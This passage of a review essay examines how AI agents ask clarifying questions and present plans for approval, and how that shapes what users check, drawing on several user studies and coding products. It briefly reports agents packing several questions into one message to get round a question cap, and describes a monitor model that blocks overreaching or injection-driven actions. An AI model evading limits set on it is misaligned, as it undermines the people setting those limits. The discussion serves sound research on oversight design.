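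The setting exaggerates the risk, since the assistant had a hidden slant and interrupted people before they had finished thinking. An agent that offers openly contrasting drafts at the user's request should steer less. But the interviews show that people's impressions can't establish whether an agent steered them. Some DiscoverLLM users said it "anticipated what I was thinking", but they could have felt this whether the model had uncovered a preference or supplied one.

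*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about people who revise their grading criteria after seeing a model's outputs. They may have discovered what they care about, or they may be reacting to what those particular outputs happened to contain. Researchers could distinguish the two by randomly showing similar users different sets of options. If the users' final requirements depended on which set they saw, the options created at least part of the preference.

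An agent that silently picks a tone instead of offering options still shapes what the user ends up with, and the user never sees an alternative. When an agent does offer options, it can make them easy to reject. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) tested an assistant for people who were bored with their content feed but couldn't say what they wanted instead. It offered three or four directions to click on and a box for typing something else. In a study with 28 people, users of this assistant explored 7.4 categories of content on average, compared with 4.1 for users of a chat assistant that waited for them to begin. But the typical user typed nothing, so nearly all the directions came from the assistant's list.

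Ram and colleagues propose that systems also record which parts of a request came from the user and which began as suggestions, because users may later remember an accepted suggestion as their own idea. The essay writer could then see from the record that the restrained tone began as a reaction to two drafts, and could ask for a third draft before settling on that tone.

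## Showing a plan for approval before acting

With plan approval, the agent shows the user the steps it intends to take, and the user checks them before the agent carries them out. This is useful for tasks such as moving money or booking a repair, where the agent can't show part of the finished product as a draft.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files only after the user approves its plan. Its lead agent first asks a question if it judges the request unclear. It then writes the plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit directly or change by typing a comment. If the agent later decides that the plan has to change, it asks for approval again.

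In one example, a user asks for a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent's plan begins with a search on Amazon. The user may know that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger. The agent had no reason to ask which shop to use, but the user can correct the choice because the plan names Amazon. A step that said only "find a charger" would not have shown the user where the agent intended to search.

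### Plans, actions and dry runs

Suppose a manager asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the product team. The agent proposes this plan:

1. Open the latest version of the report in the shared folder.
2. Find the product team's mailing list.
3. Email the report to the list.

The agent has assumed that everyone on the list may see the report, but the report contains salaries and two contractors are on the list. The manager can tell from the plan if the agent has chosen the wrong team or will use email when chat would be better, and can see that no step lets them read the message before the agent sends it. But the plan doesn't name the people on the list, because the agent hasn't looked them up yet. The manager might remember the contractors when reading step 3, but the plan doesn't mention them.

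With action approval, the agent pauses before an action and shows its details, such as the file it has attached and the address it will use. The manager can see that the agent has picked an old version of the report, which the plan couldn't show. The manager still can't see that the list includes contractors, because only the list's name appears. Action approval also shows only what the agent proposes to do, so it's a poor way to find steps the agent has left out.

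In a dry run, the agent works out what its actions would do without making any changes. It might report that 14 people would receive the file, two from outside the company. The manager would then learn about the contractors but would still have to open the attachment to see the salaries. A dry run also misses any effect the simulation leaves out, such as the automatic forwarding of the team's email to a client.

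Users would soon tire of approving every action, so Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action by whether the user could undo it. The system always asks before it uploads a file and never asks before it scrolls a page. A button click may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether each one needs approval. When Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people try the system, half thought it needn't ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. Four wanted an option besides approving or refusing an action.

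### Supervising the plan, the actions or both

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju tested the effect of editing an agent's plan separately from the effect of approving its actions. The agent, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. These participants supervised the plan, the actions, both or neither, in groups of 60 to 64. Those supervising the plan could add, delete, reword or split steps, and those supervising the actions could approve each one, comment on it or replace it with their own. Participants earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

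The researchers chose the tasks after nine people in a pilot had rated how risky ten candidate tasks seemed. The three high-risk tasks they chose all had flawed plans and the three low-risk tasks all had correct ones, so the study can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of a bad plan.

The table shows plan quality on a scale from 1 to 5, then the share of runs with a correct result in each group.

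| Task | Risk | Original plan | Edited plan | No supervision | Actions | Plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | High | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | High | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | High | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | Low | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flights | Low | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
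| Trip to Japan | Low | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Overall, editing made the plans slightly worse, and neither kind of supervision significantly changed the average success rate, but these averages combine effects in opposite directions.

Editing helped most with the currency trades. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both trades in one step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions". The agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and could fix the plan by splitting the step. Of the 121 people who could edit it, about 14 got the right result. Supervising only the actions didn't help anyone, because the missing sale never came up for approval and participants couldn't add a step at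 that stage.

When the plan was already correct, editing could not improve it and could make it worse. The damage was clearest in the alarm task, where both plan quality and success fell significantly. The request was to move Thursday's alarm from 7:30 in the morning to 8:00 in the evening, and some participants may have taken this for a mistake and changed it. Participants also used the delete button 394 times across all the tasks, more often than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined, so some may have removed details that the agent needed.

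For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, a mistake that approving the plan couldn't prevent. People who supervised the agent's actions could catch this mistake, but they still succeeded in only 22% to 23% of their runs, compared with 3% to 6% for the others. Across all the tasks, the agent failed in about a third of the runs that had a top-rated plan, nearly always because it filled in an action wrongly or couldn't produce a valid one.

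### Trusting a plausible plan

Before the agent carried out each plan, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80% to 89% trusted it, but it failed every time. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted such plans because they looked plausible, with neatly numbered steps that covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans "look nice" and saw nothing to improve.

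The researchers counted a participant's judgment as correct if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted any other plan. In every group, participants were correct about 50% of the time, the same as if they had trusted all six original plans. Being able to edit the plans made participants less confident in them but did not help them tell good plans from bad.

This measure also has flaws. The credit card plan left out a step, so trusting it counted as a mistake, although the agent succeeded in 78% of unsupervised runs. Trusting the Japan plan counted as correct, although the agent almost always chose the wrong itinerary when it carried out the plan. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust because both the plan and its result were wrong.

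Participants were also checking plans for errands that weren't their own, so the study tests whether people notice an agent's mistakes, not whether they notice that it has misunderstood what they want. In the flight task, for example, the user mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for flights to Amsterdam and back tomorrow. The researchers rated a plan to book tomorrow's flights as correct. A real traveller would know whether tomorrow was the right day, but participants could only compare the plan with the request. Real users may therefore catch some misreadings that participants couldn't. Current models would also make fewer planning errors than GPT-3.5-turbo, but their remaining errors would probably look just as plausible.

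### Getting a faulty plan corrected

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how users can fix a bad step once they spot it in a plan. Its prototype, AMBIPOM, draws the plan as a chart of linked steps. Users can comment on the whole plan, comment on a selected part, or edit the chart directly.

Thirteen people from one industrial research lab tried two versions of the system, in varying order. The basic version let them comment on the whole plan and make simple edits, such as adding or rewording a step. The full version also let them comment on a selected part and merge or split steps, either by hand or automatically. With each version, participants answered four questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, starting from plans that could contain errors.

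| Average result | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Plan completeness, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of direct edits, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Mental effort of comments, out of 7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Rounds of editing and running | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Separate operations | 30 | 45 |

The extra tools made corrections feel easier but didn't save time or lead to more correct answers. Accuracy differed by four answers out of 52, which is too small a difference to show that the tools reduced accuracy.

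The full version added both comments on part of a plan and structural edits, so this comparison can't separate their effects. People using that version found that comments took less effort than direct edits, but said direct edits matched their intentions slightly better (6.2 out of 7, compared with 5.8). When He and colleagues later grouped the answers by the tools people had used, automatic merging and splitting was associated with better plans and more correct answers than commenting on a selected part. But participants chose their own tools, so the problems they were trying to fix could explain the difference.

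A second experiment, without human participants, shows more clearly when comments on one part of a plan work. The researchers broke working plans in known ways and gave a language model instructions for repairing them. On arithmetic problems, the repaired plans produced the right answer 84% of the time when the instruction applied to the whole plan and 54.5% of the time when the model saw and rewrote only a selected part, averaged over five kinds of repair.

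The better method depended on the repair. For rewording a step, working on the selected part succeeded slightly more often than commenting on the whole plan, at 90% compared with 86%. For adding a missing step, it succeeded only 13% of the time, compared with 86% for commenting on the whole plan. A user who notices that something is missing should therefore probably comment on the whole plan. One participant compared this to "rolling a dice" because the model might rewrite steps that were already right, but in the experiment at least 97% of the other steps stayed the same on average.

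Ten of the 13 participants checked a plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change. That was safe because the plans only looked things up and did calculations, whereas a plan that sends email would need a dry run. *Plan-Then-Execute*, by He and colleagues, suggests a similar step but doesn't test it. The agent would first simulate the entire task, and the user would check the results before deciding whether to change the plan or supervise the actions.

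### Changing the plan during the work

Users asked to approve a plan at the start may not yet know enough to judge it. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor for researchers in which an agent proposes a plan inside the user's project notes. Users can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves. They can also run one step at a time, edit its output and then revise the steps that follow, so they don't have to judge the whole plan at the start.

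Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat assistant on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat. Ratings for ease of use and for the usefulness of the results didn't differ significantly between the two. Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed. Unlike Cocoa, the chat assistant had no editable plan, step-by-step execution or editable results, so it's unclear which of these made Cocoa easier to steer.

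Participants often changed their plans after seeing partial results. One reran a search to cover papers from preferred venues and then updated the later steps. In the lab and in a week-long trial with seven of the researchers, some participants became clearer about what they wanted to explore after the first few steps. Approving the full plan at the start couldn't have revealed these emergent requirements, because participants had no results to react to yet. Asking for approval of every new step would give users more chances to change course, but Feng and colleagues warn that users can end up approving steps without checking them.

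Magentic-UI's users behaved similarly. Seven of the 12 edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences, and ten changed something while it was working. The agent didn't always adapt, and one participant complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Magentic-UI's success rate on a benchmark rose from 30.3% without a simulated user to 51.9% with one that had extra information about each task, including a plan that a person had written. This is weak evidence about the effect of plan approval, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the gain.

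### Plans compared with questions

A plan can expose an assumption that the agent didn't ask about, but the user has to read the plan, notice the assumption and foresee its consequences. Magentic-UI's users added preferences that the agent hadn't asked about. A few people in *Plan-Then-Execute* fixed the currency plan, but most people who saw the flawed plan trusted it.

The flaw in the currency plan was unusually hard to spot because participants had to remember a rule about how the agent worked. A wrong name in a list of recipients would be easier to see. But the value of a preview depends heavily on how often users notice mistakes. If the manager in the earlier salary example caught wrong teams only as often as participants fixed the currency plan, a preview would be barely better than sending the email at once.

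Users can miss an agent's assumption when they review its plan, as a case from the Magentic-UI study shows. Participants asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The agent assumed that one participant didn't live in Washington state, and the participant corrected this only while the agent was looking up prices. A step such as "find the ticket prices" would have looked reasonable in the plan. The agent could have settled the matter with a short question about where the family lived, but only if it had recognized that it was making an assumption.

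Even though Magentic-UI showed participants a plan to approve, five of the 12 wanted it to ask more questions when a request was underspecified. One said it should ask about budget and whether the user is vegan before recommending restaurants. Users can answer such questions easily, but when they review a plan, they have to notice for themselves that it doesn't mention a budget.

It therefore seems sensible for the agent to ask about gaps it has detected and use a plan to reveal the others, as Magentic-UI is designed to do. Mozannar and colleagues hypothesize that planning together has benefits, but their user study had no comparison group. None of the four studies gave some users a plan and others a question about the same vague request, so they don't show which works better. They also didn't test whether agents should write their assumptions into the steps. A step such as "Find the ticket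 prices for visitors from outside Washington" would have given the aquarium participant something to correct before the agent started.

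## What questions cost users and how they change users' checking

Researchers often measure the burden of an agent's questions by counting them, but a count doesn't distinguish necessary questions from pointless ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of two customer-service agents that each ask one question. The first asks the customer to confirm their only order, while the second asks the customer to approve a replacement product, a decision only the customer can make.

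The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of how much they help. In Zhang and colleagues' telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than when it couldn't ask any. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and scored 31.9 points higher.

### A price for each question

Zhang and colleagues propose a user-attention cost. Each question adds one unit, plus up to one more for reading effort and up to one more for avoidability. A question is avoidable if the user has already answered it, the agent could find the answer with its tools, the task doesn't depend on the answer, or the user can't know it.

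A language model acts as judge. It reads the conversation up to the question, without the reply, and scores how easy the question is to read and answer (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the answer should be (v, from 0 to 10). The cost of a conversation is then

A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)].

Suppose a shopping agent asks which size the user wants, and the judge gives the question 16 for readability and 8 for value. The question costs 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The agent then asks for a price that it could read on the product page. The judge gives this shorter, clearer question 18 for readability but only 2 for value, so it costs 1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.9 units.

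The units don't correspond to minutes or any other measure of effort. The researchers gave the two surcharges equal weight before collecting any human judgments. Like Dong and colleagues' fixed penalty per question, the formula doesn't account for when a question arrives or how many came before it.

Only optional questions count towards the cost. If company policy requires the agent to verify a customer's identity or get confirmation before cancelling an order, that exchange isn't counted. This makes sense for judging the agent, which can't avoid such exchanges, but the customer still has to reply. When the agents could ask freely, conversations averaged about 3.4 required exchanges and 2.8 optional questions.

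### Whether people find the costlier conversations more tiring

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their costs or which model had taken part. In half the pairs, both agents had asked the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time.

In the other pairs, one agent had asked more questions than the other. The annotators judged that agent's questions more burdensome 91% of the time, but they found its conversation as a whole more tiring only 62.5% of the time. The number of questions only weakly predicted how tiring a conversation seemed.

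Avoidability explains most of the agreement when the number of questions is equal. The value score alone matched the annotators' judgments of overall tiredness 74% of the time. Reading effort alone and the number of words in the questions each matched 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But the comparison barely tested reading effort, because the researchers chose pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit, and most of those differences came from value. The result is therefore weak evidence that hard-to-read questions are harmless.

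The annotators only read the conversations, so they didn't have to leave other work, find an order number or wait for the agent to continue. Since the customers in the transcripts were simulated, nobody in the study experienced the burden that the cost is meant to represent.

### Limiting the number of questions

An interruption budget is a cap on the number of optional questions an agent may ask during a task. Once the agent reaches the cap, the system blocks further optional questions and tells the agent to continue with what it knows. Zhang and colleagues tested caps of one, two and three questions with eight models on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecom and online shopping. The simulated customers opened with a general goal and gave details only when asked.

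| Cap | Reduction in user-attention cost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The third column makes the caps look better than they are, because the agents earned most of their reward without asking anything. They averaged 35.4 points when they couldn't ask questions and 49.4 when they could ask freely. With a cap of one question, they kept 86% of the total but lost half of the 14 points that questions had added.

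Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much users mind being asked. Capping questions at three lowered the average cost of a conversation from 4.42 units to 2.84, but it also lowered the score by 2.8 points, to 46.6. Without the cap, the score was therefore about 1.8 points higher per additional unit of cost. The cap is better only for users who would give up more than that to avoid one unit of cost.

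These averages combine domains with very different results. In online shopping, one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, probably because an agent can ask for several product requirements in one message. In the other three domains, it kept only 20% to 35%. A cap of three questions raised the cost of shopping conversations by 10%. The cap itself can't add questions, so the increase must come from the prompt, which stated how many questions the agent could ask.

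Agents could get round a cap by packing several questions into one message. They did this somewhat more often under the tightest cap, with more than one question in 64% of their messages, compared with 53% when they could ask freely. Even so, the number of individual questions fell by 68%. Counting each required exchange as one unit too makes more difference to the results, reducing the savings from 73%, 52% and 36% to 38%, 27% and 17%.

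No single cap on questions suits every model. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than seven points for each unit of attention when they could ask freely, while no other model gained more than 3.3. A cap of one question keeps the models that ask well from making full use of that ability. When the researchers valued a unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

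An agent that asks fewer questions has to guess more, and its guesses won't serve everyone equally well. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, point out that models fill in missing details from what they know of preferences across users, which may favour majority views. A cap on questions could therefore harm users with unusual preferences more than the average reward suggests.

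Softer controls did less to protect users' attention. Telling agents in the prompt that questions take users' time and that they should ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%. The gate adapted from Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method increased it by 4%. In a sample of the gate's decisions, 82% of the best candidate questions passed its threshold. The gate also often replaced the agent's question with another instead of blocking it.

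Three GPT models later used the gate together with a cap. They asked roughly as many questions as with the cap alone, but the judge rated those questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and the models scored 4.6 points lower at equal cost. The gate's estimates were unrelated to the judge's ratings of the questions it approved. These results are evidence more against the adapted gate than against the original method, because the adapted gate scored questions by information gain.

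### Checking questions against earlier answers

A cap limits how many questions an agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added memory-guided review. The system keeps the user's replies word for word, along with a summary of what the agent has found with its tools. Before the agent asks an optional question, the model reads this record in a separate step and approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

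Under the same caps, the review cut the user-attention cost by a further 13%, while the average score fell by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions the judge had rated 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5% of those rated 8 or higher. It also added about eight seconds of computing time per conversation, which that measure doesn't include.

The memory of saved replies matters more than the review. Without the memory, the review removed good and bad questions alike, and agents scored slightly lower than capped agents that used the same amount of attention, partly because the reviewer couldn't see answers from earlier in the conversation. In telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra's rate of repeated questions about the customer's phone line was 36% with the memoryless review, 18% when the reviewer could read more of the recent conversation, and 1% when it had the saved replies.

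But the review also blocked questions that the agent should have asked. In online shopping, it often treated the options on a product page as the user's preferences. If a page listed the available waist sizes, for example, the review would block a question about which size the shopper wanted. With the review added, over a quarter of shopping conversations contained no questions, compared with 11% under the cap alone.

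The user-attention cost is based only on the questions an agent asks, so it doesn't measure this failure. The researchers also measured the share of the shopper's withheld requirements that came out during the conversation. It was 31% when agents could ask freely, 28% with a cap on questions, and 23% with a cap and memory-guided review. Even the agents that asked freely missed more than two-thirds of these requirements, so in this domain asking too little was a bigger problem than interrupting needlessly.

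A revised rule required the reviewer to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. The rule raised the average shopping score from 40.0 to 45.2 with three GPT models. The researchers wrote it after examining the failures, and used it only for shopping because it appeared to worsen retail results during development.

The results also depend on how much the simulated customers reveal. With a limit of one question, adding memory-guided review raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 11.7 points when customers revealed only what the model asked for. The review lowered the score by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmark's original instructions, which made it easier to get information from them. Each test used only 60 tasks, and it isn't known which kind of simulated customer behaves more like real ones.

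### When people welcome questions

Some people value being asked questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran four studies in which a total of 163 people discussed their own health questions with language models. Participants valued questions about their circumstances even when these delayed the answer by several turns. People with a health problem may not know which details matter, so a question can show them what to mention. The user-attention cost leaves out this benefit because it treats every question as a burden and counts benefits only in the finished task.

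Satisfaction can do harm if it makes people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness on average. Only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. Such questions would have a low user-attention cost, which doesn't account for what users do after they answer.

### What people check after answering questions

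Zheng and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave each three everyday choices from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting an apartment and planning a night in New York. Half received the assistant's recommendation directly, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

Each choice had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't stated. In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and could install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant might ask which they preferred, but it asked about only two of the three parts.

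The study's software assembled each response from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, one for each part. Every participant saw one correct response and two that each broke one requirement. For example, if a participant wanted to fit a lock themselves, the faulty response recommended doing so, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. A faulty paragraph always respected the participant's stated preference, so the questions did not cause the fault and could not have prevented it. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the response, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two.

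After reading the response, participants either accepted it or selected the paragraphs they wanted to change and wrote a request to the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Time deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted | 61% | 76% | Yes |
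| Faulty responses accepted | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Faulty responses where the participant named the fault | 38% | 30% | No |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |

Participants who had answered questions spent less time on both correct and faulty responses, so pauses to deal with mistakes don't fully explain the difference. The times exclude answering the questions, so they don't show that the whole task became faster.

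Participants told correct responses from faulty ones about as well with the questions as without them. They accepted correct responses more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 points with them. But the questions made them more willing to accept both kinds of response. Some of this increase was reasonable, because the responses now matched their preferences. Participants asked for a different option as a matter of taste after 11% of all responses, down from 19% without questions.

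Of the 13-percentage-point increase in acceptance of faulty responses, about 8 points came from fewer people naming the fault, and the rest from fewer people asking for other changes. The study establishes that more people were prepared to use a faulty response when they had been asked questions. It doesn't establish that questions made people overlook more faults, because the drop in people naming the fault isn't significant by itself.

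The location of the fault made a clearer difference. Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted the response when the fault was in a part the questions had covered, compared with 43% when it was in the part the questions had not covered. They named the fault in 23% of cases when it was in a covered part and 37% when it was not, a significant difference. The 43% acceptance rate is close to the 39% among participants who answered no questions, which suggests that most of the extra acceptance was of responses with faults in the parts the assistant had asked about.

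The same thing could happen with the salary report from earlier sections. An agent asks which team should receive it, and the manager answers "the product team". The agent then shows a draft addressed to that team's mailing list, which includes two contractors. The manager may feel they have already settled the recipients and check only the message. The draft still breaks a requirement, even though the manager's answer was correct and the agent followed it.

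Zheng and colleagues kept the number of faults the same in both groups, but a useful question should help an agent make fewer mistakes. As a rough estimate from their acceptance rates, questions would have to prevent more than a quarter of the mistakes before users accepted fewer faulty responses. For example, if 20 out of 100 responses are faulty without questions, users would accept about 8 of them (20 × 0.39). With questions, they would accept the same number if 15 were faulty (15 × 0.52).

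A question that fills a critical gap may easily prevent enough mistakes to make up for reduced checking. A needless question prevents no mistakes, so if it also made people check less, it would do harm beyond wasting their time. Language models do ask such questions, as Pu and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. But participants in this study considered the questions useful, and a pointless question might make people more suspicious of the agent instead.

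### Why answering might reduce checking

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the assistant has understood them. In conversation, people use a question, an answer and an acknowledgement to show each other that they understand well enough to go on, which linguists call grounding. A user who has answered a question about who will install the lock may then treat the installation as finished, even though the answer didn't establish whether the parts would arrive in time.

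The ratings fit this account. Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.4 out of 7 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also reported less need to double-check (5.1 compared with 5.7) and fewer requirements to keep track of. General trust in the assistant, measured with three standard items, did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants who had answered questions seem to have thought these particular tasks were better taken care of, without thinking more highly of the assistant overall.

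When the researchers asked participants directly, 81% agreed at least slightly that the questions had made them trust the final response more. But the comparison between groups, which found no significant difference in trust, is better evidence, because participants who saw only one version couldn't know how much they would have trusted the other. A study of this size could still have missed a small effect.

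Personalization could produce much of the same pattern. The paragraphs on parts the assistant had asked about followed the participant's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a random option. People may assume that a paragraph is well considered, and read it quickly, when it visibly reflects what they just said. This would explain why they accepted more faults in those paragraphs, but it less obviously explains why they felt that the whole response needed less checking.

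Familiarity is a third possible explanation. Participants who had answered questions had already thought about two of the three parts, so they could read those paragraphs faster, which may account for some of the time saved. Familiarity alone doesn't explain why they were more willing to accept mistakes, unless they read only to confirm that the assistant had picked their option.

The study can't separate these explanations, because the users who were asked questions also got the personalized responses. A follow-up study could collect everyone's preferences on a form some days earlier, then give both groups personalized responses but have the assistant question only one group. If both groups accepted faults equally often, the questions themselves would not be the cause.

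Some users also seem to notice faults and keep them anyway. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Of those who said they had, 24% had kept the faulty paragraph, as had 90% of those who said they had only suspected something. People may overstate what they noticed once they know the answer, but some probably saw the problem and decided it wasn't worth another message. Encouraging these users to look harder would not help.

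### From scripted choices to real ones

Participants in the study didn't have to live with a bad recommendation, such as a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive or a hotel over their budget, so they had less reason to check than real buyers would. On the other hand, they were instructed to compare each response with the stated requirements, and few products give users that instruction. Of the 180 participants, 143 also said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI.

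Participants worked from a scenario's requirements rather than their own. Someone who really needs a lock before going on holiday is likely to remember the deadline without rereading it. Two out of three responses were also faulty, probably more than most people expect from a current assistant. If mistakes are rarer, users may check less to begin with, so questions would have less checking to reduce.

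The study tested only one kind of mistake, broken requirements, which the researchers chose partly because people could find them. In a pilot with 21 participants, six identified a broken requirement and one identified a factual error. Questions may have little effect on how often people catch factual errors if hardly anyone catches them anyway. The study also left out mistakes that contradict the user's answer, which might be easier to spot because the user has just said what they want.

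The responses in the study were about 200 words long, and the assistant always asked two questions with two options each. An agent that changes thousands of lines of code gives users far more to check, and it may ask open questions at several points. Zheng and colleagues note that the timing and number of questions could matter, and that users might divide their effort differently if the responses were longer or they had a personal stake in the result. The requirements in the scenarios were also known from the start, so the study doesn't show how questions affect people who are still working out what they want.

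### Designs that might keep users checking

Zheng and colleagues propose three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to show the user what an exchange has settled and what remains open. In the lock example, the agent could say that its answer follows the user's choice to fit the lock themselves, but that it hasn't checked the delivery date against the deadline. A label such as "installation: covered" could instead strengthen the impression that nothing is left to check.

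The second approach is for the agent to check more where the user is likely to check less. The agent has a record of which topics it asked about, so it can compare those parts of its answer with the user's requirements again before showing them. For example, after asking which team should get the salary report, an agent could check the mailing list for people outside the company. This takes none of the user's time, but it depends on the agent recognizing the requirement.

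The third is to follow the answer with a question that prompts the user to examine it. For example, the assistant could ask them to compare the proposed installation date with their deadline. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before continuing. They add to the burden of questions, so Zheng and colleagues recommend using them only where a mistake would matter.

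Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions designed to make people think critically about an AI system's plans, which people often trust because they look plausible. In the study, 214 people reviewed the system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no extra questions.

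People asked to identify assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those asked to consider changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in these rates. Neither kind of question clearly beat having no extra questions, so the result is stronger evidence for choosing questions about assumptions over questions about changes than for using either kind. The extra questions didn't significantly increase the mental effort participants reported.

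Ghosh and colleagues got the opposite result in a second analysis, which used a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and tasks. In that model, the odds of correctly judging whether the work contained errors were less than half as high for people who identified assumptions as for people with no extra questions. They still recommend questions about assumptions, but because the results are so inconsistent, a developer would need to test these questions in the actual product.

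A developer who relied on user ratings instead of such a test could easily keep the wrong questions. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most faulty work. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, in which people were often frustrated by the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice.

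## Clarification and approval in coding products

Coding agents pause for user input either to ask a clarifying question or to request permission. Permission prompts appear when the product's rules require approval for a type of action, whether or not the model is uncertain, so an agent can show many of them without clarifying what the user wants.

### Question tools, plan modes and permission prompts

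In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model asks the user questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic, each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each, and an application can let the user type a different answer. The application can also have the model attach a mockup to each option, such as a page layout, so that the question serves as a kind of preview. The agent waits for the reply. Subagents, which the main agent starts for parts of a job, can't use the tool, so a subagent that is missing information has to guess or report the problem to the main agent.

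OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a similar tool. Rao's *request user input tool* allows up to three questions at a time but instructs the agent to prefer one unless several independent decisions are holding up the work. Cunningham's *Improve Default mode prompt* describes the tool as available only in Codex's plan mode and strengthens the default mode's instructions to carry out the task. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026), OpenAI published test versions in September 2026 with a tool for asking questions without stopping work. An agent that can keep working while it waits has less reason to put off a question, but it may build on a guess that the answer shows to be wrong.

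In the plan mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, the model explores the code and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit anything until the user approves. It asks questions especially often at this stage. The user has three main choices: approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or send it back with comments. Users can also edit the plan's text. Users who pick the first option no longer approve individual actions, although reviewing actions can catch mistakes that reviewing the plan misses, and vice versa.

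Claude Code's auto mode is a response to approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. In auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar systems or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode by default. The mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a saved set of instructions relies on them.

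The second model is unlikely to make up for questions the agent no longer asks. Suppose a user wants a login page, and the agent builds one with passwords when the company uses single sign-on. Every edit falls within the request, so the second model has no reason to block any of them. The ask tool remains available, and Anthropic still sends the model's questions even to users who have turned off permission checks.

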